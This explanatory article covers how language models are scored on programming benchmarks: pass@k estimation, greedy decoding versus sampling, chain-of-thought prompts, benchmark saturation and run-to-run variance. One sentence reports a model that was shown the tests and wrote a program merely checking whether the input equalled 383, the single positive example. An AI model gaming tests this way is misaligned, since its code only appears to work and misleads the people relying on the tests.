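# Greedy decoding and chain-of-thought prompting in measuring how well language models write code

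## How a language model is scored on programming tasks

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and software around the model uses those probabilities to produce a reply. When the text describes a programming task, the reply can contain a working program. Since about 2021, researchers have mostly measured this ability by giving a model a fixed set of short tasks, testing the programs it writes by running them, and reporting the share of tasks it solves.

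That share depends on the model, the tasks, and the setting, meaning everything else the evaluator chooses: the wording of the prompt, the rule that turns probabilities into text, the number of programs per task, and the output budget (the largest number of tokens the model may produce). Greedy decoding and chain-of-thought prompting are two such choices. Papers often report them as rival conditions, although an evaluator can use both at once.

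### From a task to a score

Here is a small task in the style of the best-known benchmark, HumanEval:

```python
def count_vowels(text: str) -> int:
    """Return the number of vowels in text.
    >>> count_vowels("banana")
    3
    """
```

The evaluator puts this text into a prompt and passes it to the model. Much of the procedure comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval and OpenAI's Codex model. Each prompt consisted of a header, the function's signature (its name and arguments) and its docstring (the description between triple quotes). Codex then continued the text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and produces, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a bracket or a run of spaces. Python uses a lot of indentation, so adding tokens for runs of spaces let Chen and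 colleagues represent code with about 30% fewer tokens.

Codex would continue past the end of the function and start writing others, so the evaluators stopped it at the first unindented line that began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. Models trained for conversation tend to surround their code with explanation, so the evaluator has to extract the program from the reply. Evaluators usually ask the model to mark where the code begins and ends. For HumanEval and MBPP, *OpenCodeInterpreter* (2024) requests all the code in one code block, while Cui and Wang (2023), in *Ada-Instruct*, request a PYTHON tag before and after it. A script then copies whatever lies between the markers, so a correct program with a missing marker may count as a failure.

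Next the program runs. Nobody has checked it for safety, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox that kept it away from the host machine and the network. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, follow the same outline five years later: they extract the Python code, execute it with the benchmark's assertions in an isolated process, and count it as correct only if every assertion passes. An assertion is a line of code that states an expected result. For the vowel task the tests might be:

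```python
assert count_vowels("banana") == 3
assert count_vowels("") == 0
assert count_vowels("Apple") == 2
```

A program whose body is `return sum(c in "aeiou" for c in text)` passes two of these and fails on "Apple", because it doesn't count the capital A. The task then counts as unsolved, with no partial credit, so a trivial slip lowers the score as much as a serious error. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a model named its function `all_prefixes_of_strings` where the tests called `all_prefixes_for_list`, and the run ended in an error.

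Running tests replaced an older method, which scored a model's program by how much its text overlapped with a reference solution. Two programs can do the same thing while sharing almost no text, and Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often overlapped more with the reference than correct ones did.

A program can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MBPP benchmark, which has three assertions per task. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test string contained the character more than twice, so programs that deleted every occurrence passed. The researchers wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. Their model had solved 33 of these under the normal tests but solved only 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of its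 apparent solutions were wrong. The usual MBPP prompt also shows the model the tests. When asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (a particular integer sequence), the model once wrote a program that checked whether the input was 383, the only positive example among the assertions.

### Choosing the next token

A language model writes a program one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one to add. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or a stop sequence, or reaches the output limit.

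Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a positive number T that reshapes the probabilities. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, sampling at temperature T uses

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1 the likely tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely ones, and above 1 the differences flatten.

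Suppose the model has reached the first line of the body of `count_vowels` and only three tokens are possible: `return` would start a one-line solution, `count` a counter, and `vowels` a list of the vowels. At T = 0.5 the exponent 1/T is 2, so the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the third column.

| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
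|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.500 | 0.658 | 1 |
| `count` | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0 |
| `vowels` | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, half of all sampled programs begin with something other than `return`. At a temperature of 0.5, about a third do, and under greedy decoding, none do.

Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.7, it keeps `return` and `count`, whose combined probability is 0.8, and rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375. Chen and colleagues used p = 0.95 whenever they sampled. At T = 1, this would keep all three tokens. At T = 0.2, it would discard `vowels`, because the low temperature raises `return` to about 0.92 and leaves `count` at 0.07. The effect of p therefore depends on the temperature, and a paper that reports only one of them leaves the decoding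 rule partly unspecified.

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. The formula divides by zero at T = 0, but most software accepts that value and uses greedy decoding. *EVALOOOP* (2025), a test of how robustly models program, specifies greedy decoding this way, with temperature 0.0 and top-p 1.0. Evaluators cannot always choose greedy decoding. When *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested mathematical reasoning, the interfaces to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview gave users no control over decoding, and the same prompt produced different replies.

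Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token at each step, so it can miss the most probable program. Suppose the next token is `return` with probability 0.5 or `count` with probability 0.3, and the likeliest token after each has probability 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. Greedy decoding chooses `return`, although the best pair starting with `count` has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the best pair starting with `return` has only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Austin and colleagues tried searching for more probable programs with beam search, which carries several partial programs forward in parallel. It did worse than any temperature they tested, because its output often repeated lines of code endlessly.

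### Direct and chain-of-thought prompts

The prompt shapes the probabilities before any decoding rule touches them. A direct prompt asks for the program without asking for reasoning first. For the vowel task it could read:

```text
Complete the Python function below. Put the finished code in one code block.

[signature and docstring of count_vowels]
```

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to write out reasoning steps before the program. It can be the same text with one more line:

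```text
Complete the Python function below. Put the finished code in one code block.

[signature and docstring of count_vowels]

Let's think step by step.
```

A typical reply to the direct prompt starts with the code. A reply to the longer prompt might first note that vowels can be capitals and that the function should convert the text to lower case before it counts. This reasoning can help because the model computes its next probabilities from text that now includes those sentences, so a call to `lower()` becomes more likely when the code begins.

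Chain-of-thought prompting comes from work on arithmetic and logic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples into the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, each showing the intermediate steps before the answer. When the reasoning came after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Yu and colleagues used the same sentence for code, and it is the only difference between their direct and chain-of-thought prompts.

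Some direct prompts also forbid prose. *SamatNext v0.2-B* (2026), a study of small code models, uses a HumanEval prompt that restricts the response to Python, with no explanation, and stops generation after 192 tokens. To get a chain of thought from those models, an evaluator would have to change the instruction, raise the token limit, and possibly change the extraction method.

A chain-of-thought prompt also differs from a reasoning model. The prompt is an instruction to an ordinary model, and the evaluator can delete it. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long reasoning trace before its answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. In the models that Huang and colleagues study, special tags separate the trace from the solution. One of them, Qwen3-32B, has an official switch that turns the trace on or off without changing the weights. Many reasoning models have no such switch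 and produce a trace even when given a direct prompt.

### Two choices, four conditions

Decoding settles which token to take from a given set of probabilities, while prompting changes the text on which those probabilities depend. An evaluator can set either one and leave the other alone, which gives four basic conditions, all of them in use:

| | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
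| Greedy decoding | Cui and Wang on code | Wei and colleagues on arithmetic; Yu and colleagues on code |
| Sampling | Chen and colleagues; Austin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues on arithmetic |

Kojima and colleagues write that any decoding strategy would have worked with their prompt and that they chose greedy decoding for simplicity. The lower right cell is for *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the chain-of-thought prompt but replaced greedy decoding with sampling. They sampled many lines of reasoning and took the most common final answer, which raised GSM8K accuracy by 17.9 percentage points over chain of thought with greedy decoding.

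A comparison labelled "greedy versus chain of thought" is ambiguous. "Greedy" probably means greedy decoding with a direct prompt, but "chain of thought" could mean a chain-of-thought prompt with either greedy decoding or sampling. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with greedy decoding and a direct prompt, 57% with sampling and a direct prompt, and 62% with sampling and a chain of thought. A paper that reported only the first and last figures would suggest that chain of thought adds 2 percentage points, but it adds 5 when both prompts are used with sampling. With other figures, the same comparison could overstate the gain.

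An evaluator chooses the decoding method and the prompt separately, but their effects can overlap. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) reports that changing only the decoding can lead a model to write out its reasoning. The method picks the second, third or a lower-ranked token at the first step, then continues greedily. In many cases, the model then reasons before answering, even though the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

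### Different customs for code and mathematics

In the early 2020s many papers scored code using greedy decoding without a chain of thought (the upper left cell of the table) and mathematics using greedy decoding with one (the upper right). Cui and Wang, who fine-tuned models on synthetic instructions and tested them in both fields, did the same, reporting the share of tasks solved with no worked examples. They say they chose these settings to compare their results with earlier work. For code that was *Code Llama* (2023), the report on Meta's code models, and for mathematics it was *WizardMath* (2023).

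The code and math evaluations both used greedy decoding and differed only in the prompt. *Code Llama* states that its single-attempt scores come from greedy decoding and doesn't mention chain of thought, while the corresponding table in *WizardMath* is labeled "CoT" and omits the decoding rule. A reader comparing the two tables could easily mistake "greedy" and "CoT" for two values of one setting.

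A plausible reason for the split is that a HumanEval prompt in its original form breaks off inside a function, where the natural continuation is code rather than prose. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, however, Wei and colleagues had found that the largest models' accuracy more than doubled when the prompt contained reasoning.

Decoding settings for code benchmarks were never uniform. Austin and colleagues drew 80 programs per MBPP task at temperature 0.5. *LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first general models of that name, gives single-attempt code scores sampled at temperature 0.1, which is nearly greedy. *Code Llama* switched to sampling, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, for pass@10 and pass@100, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes. In a single table, Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding for open models and temperature 0.2 for models available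 only through a company's interface.

Both practices are still used in 2026, at least in research on small or experimental models. *SamatNext v0.2-B* uses greedy decoding and a direct prompt on HumanEval. *Loop Dropout* (2026), which covers a new model architecture, uses greedy decoding on mathematics and starts the reply with "Let's think step by step".

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on decoding and prompting comes from a handful of task sets.

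| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | A short Python function from its signature and docstring |
| MBPP | 974, of which 500 for testing | A beginner-level Python function from a sentence or so of description |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Practical Python code that calls functions from many libraries |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | The same, on a harder subset of the tasks |
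| LiveCodeBench | 400 at first release, over 1,000 by the sixth | Solutions to recent programming-contest problems, with new ones added over time |
| CodeContests | 165 in the test set | Complete programs for contest problems |
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | A HumanEval function and a second, harder function that calls it |

CodeContests comes from DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). MBPP Pro, a companion to HumanEval Pro, has 378 tasks constructed in the same way.

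HumanEval is now nearly saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one that can no longer distinguish between models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score 95% or more on both HumanEval and MBPP, and that most of the remaining errors come from faults in the data. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a model that scores 95% fails about eight of them, each worth 0.6 of a percentage point. A better prompt or decoding rule can therefore raise the score very little.

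Harder benchmarks leave models more room to improve. In tests by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini solved 96.2% of HumanEval but 76.2% of HumanEval Pro, and *Vibe Coding* reports that models are still far below the human baseline of 97% on BigCodeBench. LiveCodeBench falls somewhere in between. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that the top models' scores on it still differ somewhat but have begun to bunch together, even though new problems are added regularly.

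## What greedy decoding measures, compared with sampling

Greedy decoding produces one program per task, and greedy pass@1 is the share of tasks whose program passes. Sampling can produce a different program at every attempt, so the evaluator has to decide how many programs to draw and how to combine the passes and failures into one number. Most evaluators since 2021 have used the method that Chen and colleagues developed for Codex.

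### Pass@k and how to estimate it

An evaluator could measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, by drawing exactly k programs per task and checking whether any of them works. Earlier work did this, but the result is noisy, because one lucky program turns an unsolved task into a solved one. Chen and colleagues instead drew n programs per task, with n larger than k (200 programs, for values of k up to 100). They counted the c programs that passed and estimated, for each task,

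pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n programs, and C(n−c, k) of those picks contain only failures. If the pick is random, the ratio C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is the chance of getting no working program, so the formula, 1 minus this ratio, gives the chance of getting at least one. If fewer than k programs failed, every pick contains a working program and the estimate is 1.

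If n = 10 and c = 3, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1, which is the share of programs that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. With n = 200 and k = 100, the number of possible picks has 59 digits, so the code that Chen and colleagues published multiplies a series of simple fractions instead. For n = 10 and k = 5, the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 1/12, which equals 21/252.

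Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − r)^k, where r is the observed pass rate c/n, consistently gives too low a value. In the example, it gives 0.83 instead of 0.92. The formula assumes that each program is put back before the next is picked, so the same failure can be picked twice. They also show that a small error remains even when n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve merely because evaluators drew more samples from it.

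The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. To see why, let p be the true chance that one sampled program passes. All k programs fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the ratio in the formula should average out to that. The number of passing programs follows a binomial distribution, and the average of the ratio is

Σ [C(n−i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)

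summed over i from 0 to n−k, because the ratio is zero for larger i. Writing out the factorials shows that C(n−i, k) · C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n−k, i). Taking (1−p)^k outside the sum then leaves

(1−p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)

and the remaining sum is 1 by the binomial theorem.

For example, when n = k = 2 and p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The number of passes is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For these counts, the unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.625.

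A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k estimates for its tasks, and the averaging has to come last. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that their largest Codex model solves in a single sample with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average 0.36. With 100 independent samples at those rates, the model is almost certain to solve the first two problems and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 over the three is about 0.80. Calculating pass@100 from the average pass rate instead would give almost exactly 1, because it would treat the hardest problem as if the model solved it in 36% of samples.

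### The best temperature depends on k

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's tasks with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100. Greedy decoding could not have produced this increase because it produces the same program on every attempt, so its pass@100 equals its pass@1.

Extra samples help only if they differ, and temperature controls how much they differ. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A high temperature makes each program a little less likely to work, which lowers pass@1. But pass@100 requires only one success among 100 programs, and a more varied set is more likely to contain one.

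A row of pass@k figures in a paper may therefore mix settings. *Code Llama* reports HumanEval scores of 48.8% for pass@1, 76.8% for pass@10 and 93.0% for pass@100 for its 34-billion-parameter model. The first figure comes from greedy decoding, and the other two come from sampling. Part of the rise from 48.8% to 76.8% comes from the extra attempts, but readers can't separate that part from the effect of the change in decoding using these figures alone.

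Pass@k for large k also assumes that somebody can recognise the working program. A programmer without tests has to pick one sample some other way. Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Choosing by probability therefore worked better than choosing at random, but it missed many problems that another of the samples solved.

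### One path against an average

Greedy pass@1 and sampled pass@1 share a scale but measure different things. Greedy pass@1 tests the one output the model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Sampled pass@1 averages over all the outputs the model might produce, weighted by how likely each one is. Either score can be higher than the other, as two invented tasks show.

In the first task, a correct program has 50 tokens. At each step, the right token has probability 0.98 and one wrong token has probability 0.02. Choosing the wrong token even once makes the program fail. Greedy decoding always picks the right token, so it passes. Sampling at temperature 1 passes only if it picks the right token all 50 times, which has probability 0.98^50, or about 36%.

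In the second task the model makes one choice, between a wrong approach with probability 0.4 and two right ones with probability 0.3 each. It then implements the chosen approach without error. Greedy decoding takes the wrong approach every time and fails. Sampling at temperature 1 passes 60% of the time.

Other decoding rules land in between, and not always where one might expect:

| Decoding rule | 50 fragile tokens | Wrong approach likeliest |
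|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| T = 0.2 | nearly 100% | 32% |
| T = 0.5 | 98% | 53% |
| T = 1 | 36% | 60% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.95 | 100% | 60% |

Halving the temperature removes almost all the slips, because it squares the 49 to 1 odds in favor of the right token. Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes them entirely, even at temperature 1, because the right token's 98% probability exceeds the cut-off by itself. Top-p doesn't change the choice between approaches. For these two tasks, then, the worst of the damage from sampling comes from rare bad tokens, and an evaluator can exclude those while keeping the variety.

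Real programs contain both situations. In *Hot or Cold?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how hard each token of correct Python programs was for the model CodeGen to predict. Most tokens were easy because the syntax left little choice. The hard ones were mostly at the start of lines, especially the first line of an indented block, where the first token determines whether the line is a loop, a condition or a return. On HumanEval, the first token of a block was on average harder to predict than about 80% of the tokens in its program.

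Zhu and colleagues then used a high temperature for those opening tokens and a low one everywhere else. With CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model, this method reached a pass@15 of 40.9% on HumanEval, compared with 36.0% for the best of four fixed temperatures. The gain is consistent with variety helping at the decisions and hurting between them. When they tuned the same method for pass@1, the best temperatures were close to zero for both the opening tokens and the rest.

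The Codex paper (Chen et al.) has an example close to the second invented task. It shows eight samples, drawn at temperature 0.8, for a function that tests whether a number is prime. The most common program, which appears three times, is a short loop that tries every divisor from 2 to n − 1. It is wrong because it counts 1 as prime, which the docstring rules out. Three other samples are correct, and each is written differently. Eight samples are too few to tell which program greedy decoding would have produced, but the loop is an obvious candidate.

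On any one task, the greedy score and sampled pass@1 differ by at most 1 − q, where q is the probability that sampling reproduces the greedy program exactly. If the greedy program passes, the greedy score is 1 and sampled pass@1 is at least q. If it fails, the greedy score is 0 and sampled pass@1 is at most 1 − q. At temperature 1, both invented tasks reach this limit, with q at 0.36 and 0.4 and differences of 0.64 and 0.6. As a model gives its greedy program more probability, q approaches 1 and the decoding rule matters less.

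### Why greedy decoding became the custom

The most obvious reason to use greedy decoding is that it takes less computation. One greedy pass over HumanEval generates 164 programs. Estimating pass@k with 200 samples per task generates 32,800, and each of them has to be run against the tests.

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so two laboratories using the same model and prompt should get the same score, but in practice repeated greedy runs do not always give the same result. *EVALOOOP* cites reproducibility as a reason for using greedy decoding throughout its main experiments.

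The third reason is that greedy decoding did well. Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues (2022), in *PANGU-CODER*, a report on code models from Huawei, varied temperature and top-p on HumanEval with 50 samples per task. Low values of both gave the best pass@1, and they described these settings as essentially equivalent to greedy decoding. They then used greedy decoding to track the model's progress during training because it was much more efficient.

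The reported settings for pass@1, a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.4, can make sampling equivalent to greedy decoding even though the temperature isn't zero. If the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.4 after the temperature adjustment, top-p discards all the others. Only one token would remain even if two were tied at 0.5 each, so the choice is random only when three or more tokens have nearly equal probabilities. The published scores are consistent with this. The smaller model's 17.07% and the larger model's 23.78% correspond to 28 and 39 of 164 tasks, and an average over varied samples would rarely equal a whole number of tasks.

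Greedy decoding's advantage over well-chosen sampling was slight, however. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the best pass@1 they could get from ordinary temperature sampling with top-p 0.95:

| Model | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled | MBPP, greedy | MBPP, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 23.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| InCoder-6B | 14.0 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| CodeGeeX-13B | 18.9 | 18.0 | 13.6 | 13.4 |

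Greedy decoding and sampling each score higher in three of the six comparisons, and no gap exceeds 1.6 percentage points. The comparison slightly favours sampling, because the sampled figure is the best of several temperatures and the greedy figure comes from a single run. For models of that generation, greedy decoding could stand in for low-temperature sampling and took less compute. That justified the custom of using it but did not show that it was the better measure.

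### A large gap in 2024

The study that people most often cite for greedy decoding found a much bigger difference. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks. For HumanEval they drew 128 programs per task at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Greedy decoding won for every model:

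| Model | Greedy | Sampled, average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 | 48.2 | 19.5 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 | 49.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 26.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5 | 36.4 | 19.1 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2 | 35.7 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.9 | 22.6 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 25.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 28.0 | 10.8 | 17.2 |

These gaps are far too large for unlucky sampling to explain, and they change how some models rank. The strongest model lost least, but among the others size predicted the loss poorly. Yi's 6-billion-parameter model lost less than the 9- and 34-billion ones.

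Sampling lowered scores on code more than on most subjects. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it lowered Llama-3-8B's score by only 3.2 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests where another model judges the replies, most models did slightly better with sampling. A wrong token does more harm in a program than in a prose reply, because it often makes the program fail every test.

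In the conference version of their paper, Song and colleagues (2025) list greedy decoding's advantage among the things they could not explain. A low rate of slips could explain it. Suppose that slips are the only difference between the two methods and that a typical program has 50 fragile tokens, like the invented task. Llama-3-8B's fall from 58.5% to 31.8% then requires a fatal slip at about one in 80 of those tokens. For GPT-4-Turbo, one in 800 is enough. These estimates are rough, since sampling must also solve some tasks that greedy decoding fails, but they show that a small model can lose nearly half its score by leaving about 1% of its probability on bad tokens, even on problems it can solve.

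The main objection to judging sampling by this table is that it uses temperature 1 without a cut-off, which is a harsh setting for small models. Few people who wanted a good program from Llama-3-8B would choose it, and Chen and colleagues had found three years earlier that 0.2 was best for pass@1. Zhu and colleagues tried temperatures in steps of 0.1 and left everything from 1 upwards out of their graphs because scores dropped so sharply there. When they sampled at a sensible temperature, scores were within a point or two of those from greedy decoding, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

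There is still a case for sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 1, because only that setting leaves the model's probabilities as training made them, without a further decision by the evaluator. The sampled column is a sound measurement of how much probability a model puts on working programs, but it doesn't support the broader claim that greedy decoding beats sampling.

In Song and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B's score on HumanEval depends heavily on how it is measured. The model scores 32% when its samples are averaged, 59% with greedy decoding, and 92.1% when a task counts as solved if any of 128 samples is correct. The last score is higher than GPT-4-Turbo's with one attempt.

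### Smaller gaps in later results

More recent comparisons find much less difference. *EVALOOP* tests whether a model can keep a program working through repeated translation. The model writes a program from a description, describes that program in words, and writes a new program from its own description. This loop repeats until a program fails its tests, up to a limit of ten loops. On a version of MBPP with many more tests, 13 models averaged 6.38 loops with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling over five runs.

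The near-tie needs some care. The main score in *EVALOOOP* is not pass@1, and it is not a plain count of loops either. It weights each task by the square of the rounds it survives, so that a task lasting all ten rounds adds 10 to the average and one lasting five adds at most 2.5. The comparison also comes without a temperature. A separate table does vary the temperature for the same 13 models, and there the tie comes apart:

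| Model | Greedy | T = 0.2 | T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.69 | 7.64 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 7.07 | 7.19 | 7.15 |
| GPT-4o | 7.04 | 6.96 | 6.61 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 6.34 | 6.33 | 4.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.64 | 2.80 | 1.25 |
| Average of all 13 models | 6.45 | 6.40 | 5.99 |

Sampling at temperature 0.2 gives almost the same average score as greedy decoding. At 0.8 the average is clearly lower, mostly because of weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B loses more than half its score, while Qwen3-235B loses nothing. The test requires up to ten working programs in a row, so small losses would compound, and Qwen3's unchanged score is therefore stronger evidence that it tolerates sampling at 0.8 than an unchanged pass@1 would be. The objection to temperature 1 also applies to 0.8, but only for some models.

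Pass@1 itself appears in Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, a different group from the Codex team. They built PerfOrch, a system that passes each task between several models, and checked whether their use of greedy decoding had affected the results. They ran all 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench once with greedy decoding and once with each model's default sampling settings, at temperature 0.7 for Qwen 2.5 and 1.0 for the rest:

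| System | Greedy | Default sampling | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.88 | 55.70 | −2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.58 | 56.75 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.33 | 63.51 | +2 |
| Grok 3 | 57.63 | 57.63 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.58 | 56.67 | +1 |
| PerfOrch (combined) | 80.44 | 79.30 | −13 |

For the single models, the gap between greedy decoding and sampling has almost disappeared, even at the temperature that lowered Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score by 27 points. The most likely explanation is that larger and newer models assign very little probability to bad tokens.

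The agreement is closer than one might expect from a random process. If sampling made the outcome of even 100 of the 1,140 tasks a coin toss, chance would typically move a model's score by about five tasks, but none of the five models' scores moved by more than two. One sampled run per model is not enough to tell whether nearly every task was one that the model almost always passed or almost always failed, or whether the five results were unusually close by chance.

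PerfOrch is the only system in the table whose score dropped noticeably, which Chen, Qi and colleagues consider consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that greedy decoding often does better. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference is 13 tasks in a single run and the models inside PerfOrch show no such loss on their own. PerfOrch's score also differs from ordinary pass@1. The system tries its models in order of past performance, runs the tests after each attempt, keeps the first program that passes, and otherwise sends the failures for repair. Its 80.44% therefore reflects several attempts with access to the tests, which makes it closer to pass@k than to the single-attempt scores above it in the table.

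For non-reasoning models about as strong as GPT-4o, choosing greedy decoding over default sampling hardly changes the total score on short Python tasks. An evaluator who can generate only one program per task can use either. This result doesn't extend to small models, whose scores fall steeply as the temperature rises, or to reasoning models, which can repeat themselves endlessly in their long traces under greedy decoding.

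Even when their total scores are equal, the two methods may solve different tasks. If half of a benchmark's tasks were like the one with 50 fragile tokens, and the other half were tasks where the most likely approach is wrong, greedy decoding would score 50% and sampling at temperature 1 would average 48%. The scores would differ by only two points, but greedy decoding would pass every task of the first kind and none of the second, while sampling would pass some of each.

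## How far the same model's score varies from run to run

When an evaluator runs the same model twice on HumanEval with sampling, the two scores usually differ, because a task that the model solves half the time may pass in one run and fail in the next. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but small differences in how the hardware rounds its arithmetic can still change the program the model writes. Repeated runs also don't show the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and another 164 of the same kind would have given a different score, even for a model that always gave the same answer to the same task.

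### The spread under sampling

Song and colleagues drew 128 samples per HumanEval task, which amounts to 128 complete runs of the benchmark. For each of the seven models in their main comparison, the standard deviation of the score across runs was between 2.5 points (Mistral-7B) and 4.9 points (Yi-1.5-9B). The gap between a model's best and worst runs was 11 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 27.5 for Yi-1.5-9B.

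The gap between the best and worst runs is large partly because it grows with the number of runs. With 128 draws from a bell curve, the extremes typically lie about five standard deviations apart. For a comparison of two single runs, the relevant figure is the standard deviation of their difference. This is √2 times the standard deviation of one run, or nearly 4 points for GPT-4-Turbo and about 7 for Yi-1.5-9B.

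Averaging a model's score over K runs divides its standard deviation by √K. In *Light-R1*, a report on training reasoning models for mathematics, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found deviations of over 3 points between evaluations of the same model when they used 16 or fewer responses per question. With 64 responses, they reproduced published scores on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, to within about a point. Going from 16 to 64 responses should halve the noise, which is roughly consistent with these figures. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. One of their 1.5-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024, but only 0.3 on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

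### Why temperature 0 can give two different programs

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models run in. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that distance, so adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

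A model's score for each possible next token comes from many long sums like this. The GPU splits them into parts, and the split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together).

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) and the blogger Willison (2025) both describe an account from He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes the varying results to changes in batch size. The calculation usually gives the same result every time for a fixed batch, but the load on a server changes as other people's requests come and go, so the same prompt is processed in batches of different sizes. This account differs from a common explanation, that parallel parts of the calculation finish in an unpredictable order. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent the variation, because the seed controls only the random draws.

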